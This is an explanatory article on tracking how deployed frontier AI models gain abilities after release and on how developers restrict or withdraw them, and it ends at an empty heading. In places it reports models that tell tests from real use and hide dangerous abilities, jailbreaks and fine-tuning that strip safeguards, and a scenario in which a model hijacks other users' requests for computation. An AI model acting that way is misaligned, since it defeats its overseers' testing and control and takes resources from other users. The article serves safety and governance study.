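# Monitoring capability gains after release and planning deployment corrections for frontier AI systems

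## How an AI model can gain abilities after release

An AI model can be more capable months after release than it was at launch, or than its developer believed at the time. Monitoring capability gains after release means looking for that difference in a model people are already using. If the difference creates a risk, the developer may apply a deployment correction, which means restricting, changing or withdrawing the model. This mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, because some of their skills, such as finding flaws in software or advising on pathogens, could help a person do severe harm. Developers test for those skills before release, but a test result applies to one version of a model under one set of conditions, and both can change within weeks.

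### From training to release

A trained model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one small processing unit in a network affects another, and together the weights determine how the model turns an input into an output. In pre-training, the main stage of training, the developer feeds billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights in response to errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

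Post-training follows pre-training and needs much less computation. It includes fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. For example, a hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a scoring method rates them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Ordinary use does not change the weights, but developers can continue post-training after release, and the weights change whenever someone trains the model again.

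Customers rarely use a model on its own. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and filters. Most leading developers keep the weights on computers they control and let customers send requests over the internet, either through a chat page or through an application programming interface (API), which accepts requests from other software. These developers can usually inspect requests, refuse some of them, and replace the model overnight. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify such an open-weight model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the developer cannot recall it.

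### How developers judge danger

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Frameworks usually contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they call for stronger safeguards. For example, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets one threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.

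Stronger safeguards often include a safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks potentially harmful requests or outputs. If a user asks how to grow a dangerous virus, the classifier can block the answer even if the main model would have given one. Users sometimes find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. A jailbreak lets more people use abilities the model already has, but doesn't add new ones.

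For this reason, testers want to know what a model could do without its safeguards. A refusal reveals little about whether the model could have answered. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for testers to use versions without the safety training that might hide an ability, and to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from fine-tuning and expert prompting.

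Thorough elicitation is slow, so developers have also wanted a rough measure of when a new model warrants it. One such measure is effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computation, a model trained with that method and the original amount of computation has twice the effective compute. Anthropic defined effective compute in 2025 by the performance of a pretrained model, and acknowledged that it had no precise metric for improvements that come later. These improvements are called post-training enhancements, and they include anything that makes a trained model perform better without repeating its main training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on the pace of AI progress, counts them in addition to the effective compute of pre-training. A company that tracks only its own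 training runs would miss these enhancements.

### Abilities that testing missed and abilities that came later

In *Deployment corrections*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) described two ways a released model can turn out to be dangerous. Pre-release assessment may miss an existing risk, or somebody may create a new one by improving the model once it is in use.

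Tests before release can miss a model's abilities for several reasons. Testing methods were still new in 2023, and no test team can try every use that millions of customers will think of. O'Brien and colleagues also raised the possibility that a deceptive model might infer that it was being tested and behave accordingly. This was conjecture at the time, but in early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result.

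Weak elicitation is probably a more common cause. A model that fails a task when asked once, without tools, may succeed when it can run code and correct itself. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about ability that omits the elicitation method is really a claim about a test configuration. It cites work by METR, an evaluation group, in which the elicitation method affected results on certain tasks more than the model version did. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that benchmark scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice, so it can't be assumed that every model can do more than its tests show.

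Even a perfect test on release day could not have found an ability added later. Testers could at best have forecast it.

It is not always clear whether testing missed an ability or the model gained it after release. Suppose a model succeeds at a task only after ten hours of work, but testers gave it one hour. If customers could have given it ten hours on the first day, testing missed the ability. If ten hours was too expensive then and the price fell later, it makes more sense to say that the ability arrived with the price cut, even though the weights are identical in both cases. It is useful to separate the cases by what a competent tester could have tried at the time, because that determines the remedy. Abilities that testing missed call for better elicitation before release, while those that came later call for some combination of forecasts, safety margins and repeat tests.

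### Who can add ability

The developer is the most obvious source of new abilities. Companies keep fine-tuning models that are already in service, connect them to databases and tools, and release the result as an update, often under the same product name. Abilities can build up over successive updates without a new pre-training run. O'Brien and colleagues warned that such updates might escape the assessment a new model would get, and that they can follow one another quickly, whereas a base model takes months to build. These updates are the easiest changes after release to track, because the company makes them itself and can test each new version before anyone else uses it.

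Customers can also fine-tune a model through a service that some developers sell, in which the customer supplies examples and the developer trains a separate copy on them. The copy may gain skill in a narrow field, but it may also lose some of its tendency to refuse. For this reason, Anthropic doubted in 2025 that a model could pass its tests of resistance to misuse if untrusted customers had unmoderated access to fine-tuning. The examples can come from human experts or from a stronger model, whose outputs are used to train a weaker one in a process called distillation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Anyone who downloads open weights or steals closed ones can do all this on their own machines.

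Users can also extend a model's abilities without changing its weights by building a scaffold, which is software that lets the model plan, use tools and work through many steps. A simple scaffold prompts the model for a plan, runs the code it writes, feeds back the error messages and repeats until the code works. A model that gets one step in five wrong will seldom finish a twenty-step job unaided, but it may well finish if the scaffold catches each mistake as it happens. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Epoch AI's summary of early work on the subject, lists scaffolding alongside tool use, prompting, better fine-tuning data and methods of choosing among several candidate answers.

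Both people and AI models can now write scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other AI models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model whose weights stayed fixed, and raised its average accuracy from 0.488 to 0.763. This complicates monitoring because one company's new model can make another company's old model more capable, even if the second company changes nothing.

Finally, anyone willing to pay for it can use more computation on each task. The model can then reason at greater length, abandon a bad approach and start again, or make many attempts from which the user keeps the best. Developers and testers measure this computation in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models token budgets far above the usual ones and repeated chances to submit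 an answer. Scores on hard mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points, while scores on medical questions barely moved with the larger budget. More computation therefore does not help on every task, although the researchers caution that a flat result under their set-up does not rule out gains under another. Models solved around 8% of the hacking exercises from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, only at 10 million tokens or more, so a tester with a smaller budget would have recorded those exercises as beyond the model's ability.

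### One invented model over six months

A hypothetical company finishes a model named Larch in January. Its framework sets a threshold for hacking, simplified here to 60 solved exercises out of 100. (Real thresholds are seldom this simple; Anthropic deliberately does not specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has reached one.) The testers give a version without safety training a basic scaffold and 2 million tokens per exercise, and it solves 30. The company now knows how Larch performs in that set-up, but not how it would perform with a larger token budget or whether it behaved in the test as it will in use. It releases Larch through its API with a safeguard classifier and an hourly cap on each customer's requests.

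In February, an outside researcher with special access reports that Larch solves 38 exercises when it has 20 million tokens for each. Larch could already have solved the extra eight in January, but the test missed them. The company learns that its first figure was too low. It still cannot tell how much better tools would raise the score.

In March, Larch's developer lifts the hourly usage cap after customers complain. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar decision in one of their scenarios. Automated agents that used to stall a few minutes into every hour could run without a break, and many new products followed, along with some misuse. Larch's developer sees traffic rise and can read the requests, but the scaffolds that compose them run on customers' computers, and it is hard to work out from separate requests what the whole system can do. Nobody repeats the hacking test, because the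 model's weights haven't changed since January.

The April update does change the weights. The developer fine-tunes Larch to write better code and confirms the improvement on programming tests. It could check in a few days whether Larch has also become better at hacking, but it doesn't, because its framework requires a full assessment only for new models. In May a security firm uses the fine-tuning service to train its own copy on several thousand worked solutions. The developer holds the training data and could test this copy, but it hosts a great many others and has no rule for choosing which ones to examine. In June a stranger publishes a free scaffold for Larch, written by a rival company's newer model.

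The company repeats its January test in July. In the old set-up, the current version solves 41 exercises, more than before but well below 60. One tester then tries the June scaffold with 20 million tokens per exercise, and the model scores 66.

Because the company has kept the January weights, it can measure how much each change contributed to the rise. With the new scaffold and the larger budget, the old weights solve 52 exercises. Of the 36 additional exercises, 8 come from a budget that the testers could have tried at the start, 14 from a scaffold that did not yet exist, and 14 from the April update. The update added only 11 in the old set-up; its effect was larger with the better scaffold. No single change would have put Larch over the threshold, so a review of each one in isolation could have approved them all.

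The company still cannot establish whether a private scaffold took Larch past 60 well before June, or whether the request logs can be used to identify who used it. The security firm's copy also remains untested. If the company had published the weights in January, it could have run the same July test and obtained the same 66, but it would have had no logs to search and no way to alter the copies already in circulation.

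Larch's developer faces three questions that companies and governments have answered in different ways since 2023. How could it have noticed the change sooner, when part of the evidence was in its own logs and part was on other people's machines? Should it have tested again on a fixed date, at every update, or once some measurement had changed enough? What should it do in July with a model that customers have built into their products, when its options range from limits on individual users, as O'Brien and colleagues proposed, to complete shutdown?

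## 2023: the first plan for correcting models already in use

In September 2023, most research on severe risks from frontier models was about testing them before release. Several authors had also recommended monitoring models in use, but had written little about what a company should do if it found a problem. O'Brien and colleagues wrote *Deployment corrections* to fill that gap. They borrowed much of it from cybersecurity, where teams have long rehearsed how to respond to break-ins they failed to prevent. They still thought it better to design out hazards than to respond to accidents, and meant corrections as a backup.

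The plan focused on catastrophes, defined roughly as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. Some of its scenarios are therefore extreme, but most of its tools also work on smaller problems.

### What a developer can restrict

The plan contains twenty measures in five groups, many of them drawn from a 2023 paper on model evaluation by Shevlane and colleagues. A developer can combine measures and apply them differently to different customers. For instance, it might let approved auditors fine-tune a model while removing that option for everyone else.

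| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular people or groups; serve only approved ones |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts, calls to outside software, end users, or applications built on the model |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Shorten the text the model can take into account at once; reset sessions; withdraw fine-tuning; filter outputs; train a dangerous ability away; limit how many users one running copy deals with; limit what the model does on its own initiative |
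| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications; offer narrower, specialised versions; restrict tools such as web browsing |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market; cut the power to its computers; destroy the model and its data; forbid re-release until an independent review approves it |

Blocking a user doesn't affect other customers, and it works well when the developer knows who is responsible. Developers often don't know, because many people reach a model through another company's application and the developer sees only the application's account. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest identity checks and data-sharing agreements with those companies. If the culprits are unknown or too numerous, the developer can instead serve only approved users, but the approved accounts have to be secure. In one of the scenarios, the company rejects this option because it expects attackers to break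 into approved accounts.

Caps on how often people can use a model reduce harm that depends on volume, such as mass-produced misinformation, but do very little to prevent harm that needs only one good answer, such as a design for a pathogen. A cap can also limit what a model achieves on a single long task. The invented model Larch scored 66 with 20 million tokens per exercise, so a tight cap might have given its developer some time, if users couldn't spread one task over several accounts.

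Limits on capabilities are more selective but harder to get right. Output filters are well suited to blocking biological and chemical designs, such as viral genome sequences. Shortening the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, makes long tasks harder but also breaks every application whose prompts exceed the new limit. Developers can also try to train an ability away, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning from human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability, so a jailbreak may bring it back.

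Limits on how customers use a model depend mostly on their cooperation. A developer can forbid applications in which a failure or sudden loss of the model could cause serious harm, but it has to find violations before it can act on them. Restrictions on tools are easier to enforce, at least for tools the developer supplies, though a customer's own scaffold may still be able to read the model's text and act on it.

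A shutdown stops all use of the model on computers the developer controls, including uses nobody has noticed. The developer may have to withdraw older versions too if it can't tell whether they share the fault. Even then, it can't retrieve a dangerous answer that someone has already received. Shutdown also does more damage to customers than other corrections, and in some industries a sudden loss of service could kill people.

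### Deciding before anything goes wrong

The plan's four stages are preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. O'Brien and colleagues adapted them from an incident-handling guide by NIST, the US standards agency, and gave the most space to preparation.

An incident may involve product teams, safety engineers, executives, outside auditors and government agencies, so the company has to name a team to run the process, though which team it names matters less. The suggested choice is a security operations centre, which large companies already staff around the clock to watch for intrusions. A trust and safety team, which handles abuse and harmful content, could do much of the work instead.

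The owner begins with threat models, which trace a possible catastrophe back to particular weaknesses, and sets a trigger and a response for each one. In a biological weapons example from O'Brien and colleagues, the trigger is clear evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism by similar means. The company then holds an emergency meeting, after which only safety-critical customers keep the model and everyone else goes back to the previous generation until the company has fixed the problem. A trigger could also be the model reaching a certain level of skill in a field such as virology, which might warn the company before anyone has misused the model. This kind of trigger requires somebody to keep testing the model, which Larch's developer did not do.

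Some corrections should be automatic because a person would be too slow and the harm would be irreversible. A filter has to block instructions for a pathogen immediately, since a review an hour later would be too late. Attempts to copy the model's weights out of the company also need an automatic response. O'Brien and colleagues leave people in charge of cases that no rule anticipated, and of some where acting quickly would be a mistake. For example, security teams sometimes let an intruder continue for a while to find out who it is and what they want.

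One scenario combines automatic and human decisions. A user asks a model to develop a universal antiviral, and the model hijacks other customers' requests to get more computation. Within about two hours, some 30% of answers are unrelated to the question. The company's service automatically closes to everyone except a short list of essential customers if users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. The team on duty then studies the odd answers and concludes by 5 a.m. that somebody has hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of information security are asleep, so the team leader consults the response plan and shuts the model down without them.

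This scenario shows how hard it is to choose a good trigger. Only about one bad answer in ten reaches a person who could mark it, because the rest go to other software. If all those people complained, and nobody complained about anything else, complaints would reach the 3% limit only once about 30% of answers were bad. A developer would need to know how much of a problem its trigger can detect, as well as where to set the limit.

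O'Brien and colleagues also ask whether more than one person or organisation should be able to stop a model, but leave the question open. Their example is Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the production line stop it. Shared authority makes it less likely that a reluctant executive will delay a necessary shutdown, though it presumably also makes unnecessary shutdowns more likely.

Customers need to prepare too. If a hospital or an energy company has built a model into its work, switching the model off may endanger the people the developer is trying to protect. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want contracts to require a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. A fallback also makes it easier for the developer to restrict the model without first working out what will fail. But fallbacks aren't always enough, and for a decision such as whether to launch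 a nuclear weapon, it may be safer to limit the role of AI in the first place.

### From the alarm to the return of service

Monitoring draws on repeated tests of the model, its inputs and outputs, reports from users and outside researchers, and the news. Staff classify each alert as a real incident, a known activity such as an authorised security test, or a false alarm. An analyst typically reports real incidents to the director of the operations centre, who then reports them to the chief information security officer.

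In the execution stage, the company informs the authorities and any other developers whose models may have the same problem. It then tries to contain the damage and, separately, to fix the cause. If a user is designing a pathogen with the model's help, the company can contain that incident by disabling the account. Once the user has circulated the design, containment has failed, but the company can still stop other people from using the model to do the same. It may limit access to approved customers only while it retrains the model, and then it has to check that the retraining hasn't caused a new fault.

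O'Brien and colleagues set an extremely high bar for restoring a model that has proved capable of catastrophe, and want outside auditors and testers to help decide whether it meets that bar. They also say service contracts should exempt such emergencies from uptime guarantees, because otherwise each hour offline puts pressure on the company to restore a dangerous model. The follow-up ends with a review of why the company's threat models missed the problem.

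### A raised limit and what followed

The plan's first scenario covers the kind of change Larch's developer made in March. After a long period of safe commercial use, Company A significantly raises its hourly limit on customers' prompts, and start-ups begin selling agent software to ordinary customers.

Investigative journalists then discover that opposition forces have been using agents based on Company A's model to destabilise a small country's government. Separately, an unknown actor is directing a global network of agents that has been collecting trade secrets about US computer chips through cyberattacks, targeted phishing and data analysis.

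The company learns of this from the press. Its security operations centre already has a playbook for when users stretch a model's abilities, and the manager takes the matter to the chief information security officer. They bring back the hourly limit for everyone except pre-approved customers in fields such as emergency services and energy. The company emails its customers and contacts safety-critical customers not on the approved list to discuss other systems. It also informs CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had formed that summer. Over several months it identifies the attackers and adds more restrictions and tracking, then lifts the limit again.

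The correction is fast because the company only has to reverse its own decision. Detection is much weaker, since the misuse grows into an international operation before anyone at the company knows about it. The scenario also includes no new test of the model with the agent software, either when the company first raises the limit or when it lifts the restriction months later. The model and the software are presumably at least as capable by then, so safety depends on the new restrictions and tracking. The plan recommends regular tests after release, and either point would have been an obvious time for one.

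### Why a company might hesitate

The start-ups in this scenario presumably lose much of what they had built when the limit returns. O'Brien and colleagues expected this dependence to grow as more customers adopted AI models and used them for more sensitive work. They contrasted it with two early withdrawals. Microsoft took down Tay, a chatbot, after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that invented facts, after three days. Companies were evidently willing to withdraw models, but neither of these had been available long enough for many customers to rely on it, so they are a poor guide to later cases such as the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

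A correction can also reduce the developer's revenue, damage its reputation, and lead to lawsuits if its contracts didn't reserve the right to restrict the model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend clear contract terms, an honest explanation where possible, a substitute model, and refunds or credits. These measures are sensible but limited. For example, an older model offered as a substitute may not accept the prompts a customer's application sends. Even when a contract protects the developer from liability, a customer's product can still fail if the customer never built the backup the contract required.

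Competition is a harder problem, because a cautious company pays for its own correction while a rival with a similar model may gain the customers who leave. Open-weight models may also catch up, in which case the correction only delays the danger. O'Brien and colleagues suggested sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, together with regulation and perhaps an international agreement. They also raised the possibility of a mutual insurance scheme like those in shipping, in which a shared pool covers part of a company's losses when it has to withdraw a model. Such a scheme would need rules against free riders. Most of these arrangements did not exist in 2023, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that much work remained. They also saw that companies might use the promise of corrections as a reason to release models earlier and test them less.

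False alarms can also keep a company from acting, because staff start to ignore an alert system that is too sensitive. Such a system may also lead the company to withdraw its model needlessly, while one that isn't sensitive enough may miss a serious incident. O'Brien and colleagues propose that companies require more evidence for steps that would do more harm if the alarm were false. Weak evidence would be enough to filter some outputs, but a shutdown would need much stronger evidence. This works less well when events move fast. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour, and an incident that fast would leave little time to gather evidence and escalate step by step. For such incidents, the plan relies on automatic cut-offs like those used in stock markets and nuclear power plants.

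### Later versions of the plan

A Tech Policy Press (2024) article published that December restated the four stages and the five groups of measures, and compared them with the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It found that all three lacked clear, detailed plans for incidents after release. For instance, Anthropic had promised to develop procedures for severe jailbreaks but gave no further details.

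In October 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an international group that works on the security of AI systems, produced a much more detailed manual, the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0*. It builds on a newer edition of the NIST guidance that shaped the 2023 plan, so the two have similar stages. Its containment measures are also similar: going back to an earlier model, limiting request rates, blocking users and disabling tools.

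The manual covers some things that the 2023 plan left open, including who may take a model offline. In CoSAI's sample division of duties, an incident commander is accountable for that decision, engineers carry it out, lawyers advise and the communications team is kept informed. The manual also makes providers responsible for the model's basic robustness, its built-in safeguards and the computers it runs on, and customers responsible for how their own applications use the model and for detecting incidents there.

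CoSAI also places more emphasis on evidence. A model may give different answers to the same prompt, so investigators may not be able to reproduce the failure. They need the original prompts and outputs, the settings and a copy of the weights, ideally saved before anyone changes the system. The manual also recommends practicing with a discussion exercise every quarter.

However, most of the incidents on CoSAI's list are attacks, leaks, harmful outputs or misuse. The list includes a model whose accuracy declines over time, but not one that has become more capable. A company could follow the manual and still have no procedure for the July test in which Larch scored 66, because the test involved no attack or malfunction. The 2023 plan is less practical in most respects, but under it, a company can treat a dangerous ability as a reason to act before anyone is hurt.

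### When the weights are out of reach

Almost everything in the 2023 plan depends on requests passing through computers the developer controls. O'Brien and colleagues state at the outset that the plan doesn't work for models with published weights. It fails for the same reason if somebody steals the weights of a closed model. Anyone with a copy can remove an external filter, ignore the usage policy and run the model as often as their hardware allows, even after the developer closes its own service.

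*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. (This is Kyle O'Brien, not the Joe O'Brien of the 2023 plan.) In April 2025, OpenAI reversed a bad update to GPT-4o. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

Open weights can also force another developer to correct its model. In another of the 2023 scenarios, the weights of a powerful model leak, and people use the model to write prompts that get past the filters on a rival's closed model. The rival can't repair its filters fast enough and has to withdraw its model completely. This scenario seems more likely now than it did in 2023, because open models have come much closer to closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, a study of risk management before open-weight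 releases, reports, for example, that in August 2025 gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risks.

Cloud providers keep some control over models that developers can't control themselves. Most large-scale AI services run on rented chips, so O'Brien and colleagues propose that cloud providers check the identity of large customers, such as a new customer that wants more than 1,000 chips for three months. The providers could also help trace a harmful service and switch it off. This should work best for the largest models, which few people can run at home, but it does not affect smaller models that people run on their own machines.

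O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers look for alternatives to publishing weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) are more sympathetic to open release in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They wrote it for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own models' weights. They argue that open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims and let defenders adapt a model to protect their own systems. They also argue that the added risk is small if people can already get the same ability cheaply elsewhere. But they accept that if a developer can't correct a model after release, it should treat that model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

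The most durable safeguard is probably to filter dangerous material out of the training data to keep the model from learning it. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. It greatly reduced the model's knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and the resulting models resisted attempts to teach it back to them. However, another filter made little difference to gpt-oss. A filtered model may also answer dangerous questions if a user gives it the relevant textbook. It's unclear whether filtering could work for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

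Developers can also try to train a model so that its safeguards are hard to remove, but the results so far have been disappointing. Researchers who propose such methods often report that the safeguards withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues found that when others tested them, the best result was only several hundred. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker minutes and cost tens of dollars. Only one person has to succeed, because they can publish the altered model for everyone else.

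A staged release gives a developer the chance to correct a model before publishing its weights. Tse and colleagues describe Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners examined the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI offered wider access and an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is Z.AI's own account, and it doesn't establish how much the early stages revealed. But the order makes sense, since every measure in the 2023 plan is available until the weights are published. A developer can also try to find out what others could turn the model into once they have the weights. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, Meta trains a model further in dangerous fields before it releases the weights. It also promises to update its published risk report when a closed model becomes open.

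After publishing a model's weights, a developer has to rely on indirect evidence. It can examine modified versions posted publicly, and guess how its own model is being misused from how people misuse similar closed models. Researchers have developed ways to trace a modified version to its base model and to hide identifying marks in the weights, but a determined person can defeat both. Sites that host models can check who downloads them and remove dangerous versions, but Casper and colleagues note that even Hugging Face, one of the largest, struggles to find every model that breaks its rules.

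The developer can also publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. If the developer discovers that a model it has already published poses an unacceptable risk, Tse and colleagues can recommend only shifting the response to the wider ecosystem, which in practice means hosting sites, cloud companies and whoever has to defend against the model.

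## 2023 to 2026: measuring what is added after training

If a developer can't recall a model, it needs to know before release how much other people could improve it. A developer that keeps the weights needs a similar estimate to decide how soon to test again. In 2023, developers had little basis for these estimates. Researchers had published many ways of improving a finished model, but they used different tests, so nobody could say whether a 10-point gain in mathematics was a bigger improvement than a 5-point gain on factual questions.

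### A common unit for unlike improvements

In a December 2023 study by Epoch AI and three other organisations, Tom Davidson and three colleagues proposed a common unit for measuring gains from post-training enhancements. They sorted the enhancements into five types: tools, prompting (such as asking the model to reason step by step), scaffolding, solution choice (picking one of several candidate answers), and better data for fine-tuning.

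To compare them, Davidson and colleagues asked how much more computation a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C scores p on a test, and with an enhancement it scores p\*. Let C′ be the amount of training computation with which a model would score p\* without the enhancement. Then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

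A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improves the score on this test as much as using five times the training computation would. The definition assumes efficient training, so C and C′ are the smallest amounts of computation that would produce those scores.

In an invented example, a model's score rises by 5 points each time its developer doubles the training computation, and giving the model a search tool raises its score by 12 points. The tool is therefore worth 12/5 = 2.4 doublings, so the gain is equivalent to multiplying the training computation by 2^2.4, or about 5.3.

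Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running their own experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training computation. It could have been higher, because Toolformer might also have beaten a model somewhat larger than GPT-3.

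Where they couldn't find such a pair, they estimated how scores rise with computation, as in the invented example. In one mathematics study, a new way of checking answers raised the score by 8 points, while a model pre-trained with about 200 times the computation scored 20 points higher. If every doubling of computation adds the same number of points, the 8-point gain is equivalent to using about 8 times the computation (200 to the power 8/20).

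The table gives one of their results for each type.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting: step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 times higher |
| Scaffolding: LATS, an agent that explores and compares possible actions | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
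| Solution choice: a second model picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on mathematics problems | About 0.05% | About 200 times higher |
| Data: fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests, more than 67 on harder mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) reports that most of the enhancements it examined improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, while the increase in the cost of each answer ranged from nothing to a hundredfold or more. An 80-fold increase might be unaffordable for a company with millions of customers, but someone who needs only one dangerous answer would hardly notice it.

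Davidson and colleagues estimated that the computation for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million. Fine-tuning at 0.01% of that would cost about $5,000. Many more people could afford this, and a regulator who watched only for large training runs would miss it. They advised developers to test with the best enhancements available and to leave a safety buffer for later ones. They thought the buffer could be smaller if a developer monitored its customers' use of the model and could restrict it, as O'Brien and colleagues had proposed.

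### Where the measure breaks down

The gain depends heavily on the task. Toolformer's gain was more than 20 on facts and arithmetic but about 7 on general question answering, and it was no better at translation even though it had a translation tool. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human demonstrations and ratings, had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions, which its training rewarded, but none on many other language tests. A developer worried about hacking therefore has to measure the gain on hacking, because an average over other tasks could be far too high or too low.

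The accuracy of the gain also depends on knowing how much scores rise with computation. In the invented example, if each doubling of computation added 4 points instead of 5, the same tool would have a gain of 8. If each doubling added only 1 point, the gain would be about 4,100. The tool would be no better than before, and the gain would be this large only because extra training barely raised scores on that test.

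Real estimates moved almost as much. Davidson and colleagues first put the gain from step-by-step reasoning at about 9 or more on several tests, using results from Google's PaLM models. The largest of these had too little training for its size, which made extra computation look less useful than it was. When they repeated the estimate with Anthropic's models, it fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests. On an eighth it was 0.05, which would mean that step-by-step reasoning was harmful, even though it had raised the larger model's score on that test by more than 10 points. The estimate was so low because the larger model happened to do worse than the smaller one.

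Some abilities allow no sensible comparison. A model that can't run commands can't repair a server, however long its training, so there is no meaningful gain to calculate for a scaffold that lets it run them. This is a serious drawback for monitoring, because enhancements that make a new kind of task possible are among those a developer would most want to know about.

Enhancements can also overlap. If one has a gain of 5 and another a gain of 4, their combined gain might be 20, but it might be little more than 5 if they correct the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns, but few papers had measured enhancements both separately and together. Enhancements can also make each other more effective, as when the April update to the invented model Larch helped more with the better scaffold than without it.

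Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, but they thought the estimates together showed that cheap enhancements can improve a model as much as 10 to 100 times more pre-training compute would. That seems a fair rough summary of published methods, though researchers tend to publish the tests on which their methods did well.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR reported an experiment that avoided some of these problems by holding the base model fixed. METR gathered 195 fairly easy tasks in 12 groups. The tasks included repairing a server, building a small website, making rough numerical estimates, and answering difficult science questions. An agent could use up to 500,000 tokens on each task.

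METR wanted to measure separately how much OpenAI had improved GPT-4 after pre-training and how much METR could improve it further. For the first measurement, it tested three versions of GPT-4 with the same basic scaffold, which let the model run commands and Python code. The versions were the raw pre-trained model, the first public release and the June 2023 update. For the second measurement, it kept the June version and improved the agent around it by switching to OpenAI's format for using tools, then adding tools for browsing, editing files and organising its reasoning. In the most elaborate version, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at every step and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them.

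Raw GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks, and the June update completed 30%. METR's improvements raised that to 38%, but the 30% and 38% figures each had a margin of error of about 6 points, so the difference wasn't statistically significant. METR also ran its best agent on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. Switching that agent to GPT-4 raised its score about as much as all of OpenAI's post-training had raised GPT-4's.

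METR concluded that testers should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before they judge how dangerous it could become, since a model without this training may look almost helpless. It also concluded, tentatively, that once a developer has done this competently, it seems hard for anyone else to raise the model's abilities dramatically, though METR still expected substantial room for improvement.

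Both figures have weaknesses. METR spent only a day or two adapting its prompt to the raw model, so 5% is probably too low and the estimate of OpenAI's contribution too high. METR could also fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's commercial service, and someone who stole the weights could do more. The tasks weren't especially dangerous, and OpenAI may have left more room for improvement in skills it had no commercial reason to train.

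METR had already suggested that developers add a safety margin to their test results to account for their own further training before the next test and for whatever outsiders might do, particularly with stolen weights. Its results suggest that the margin for the developer's own training should be the larger of the two. This makes monitoring easier, since a developer knows when it has trained a model again.

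### A forecast of future gains

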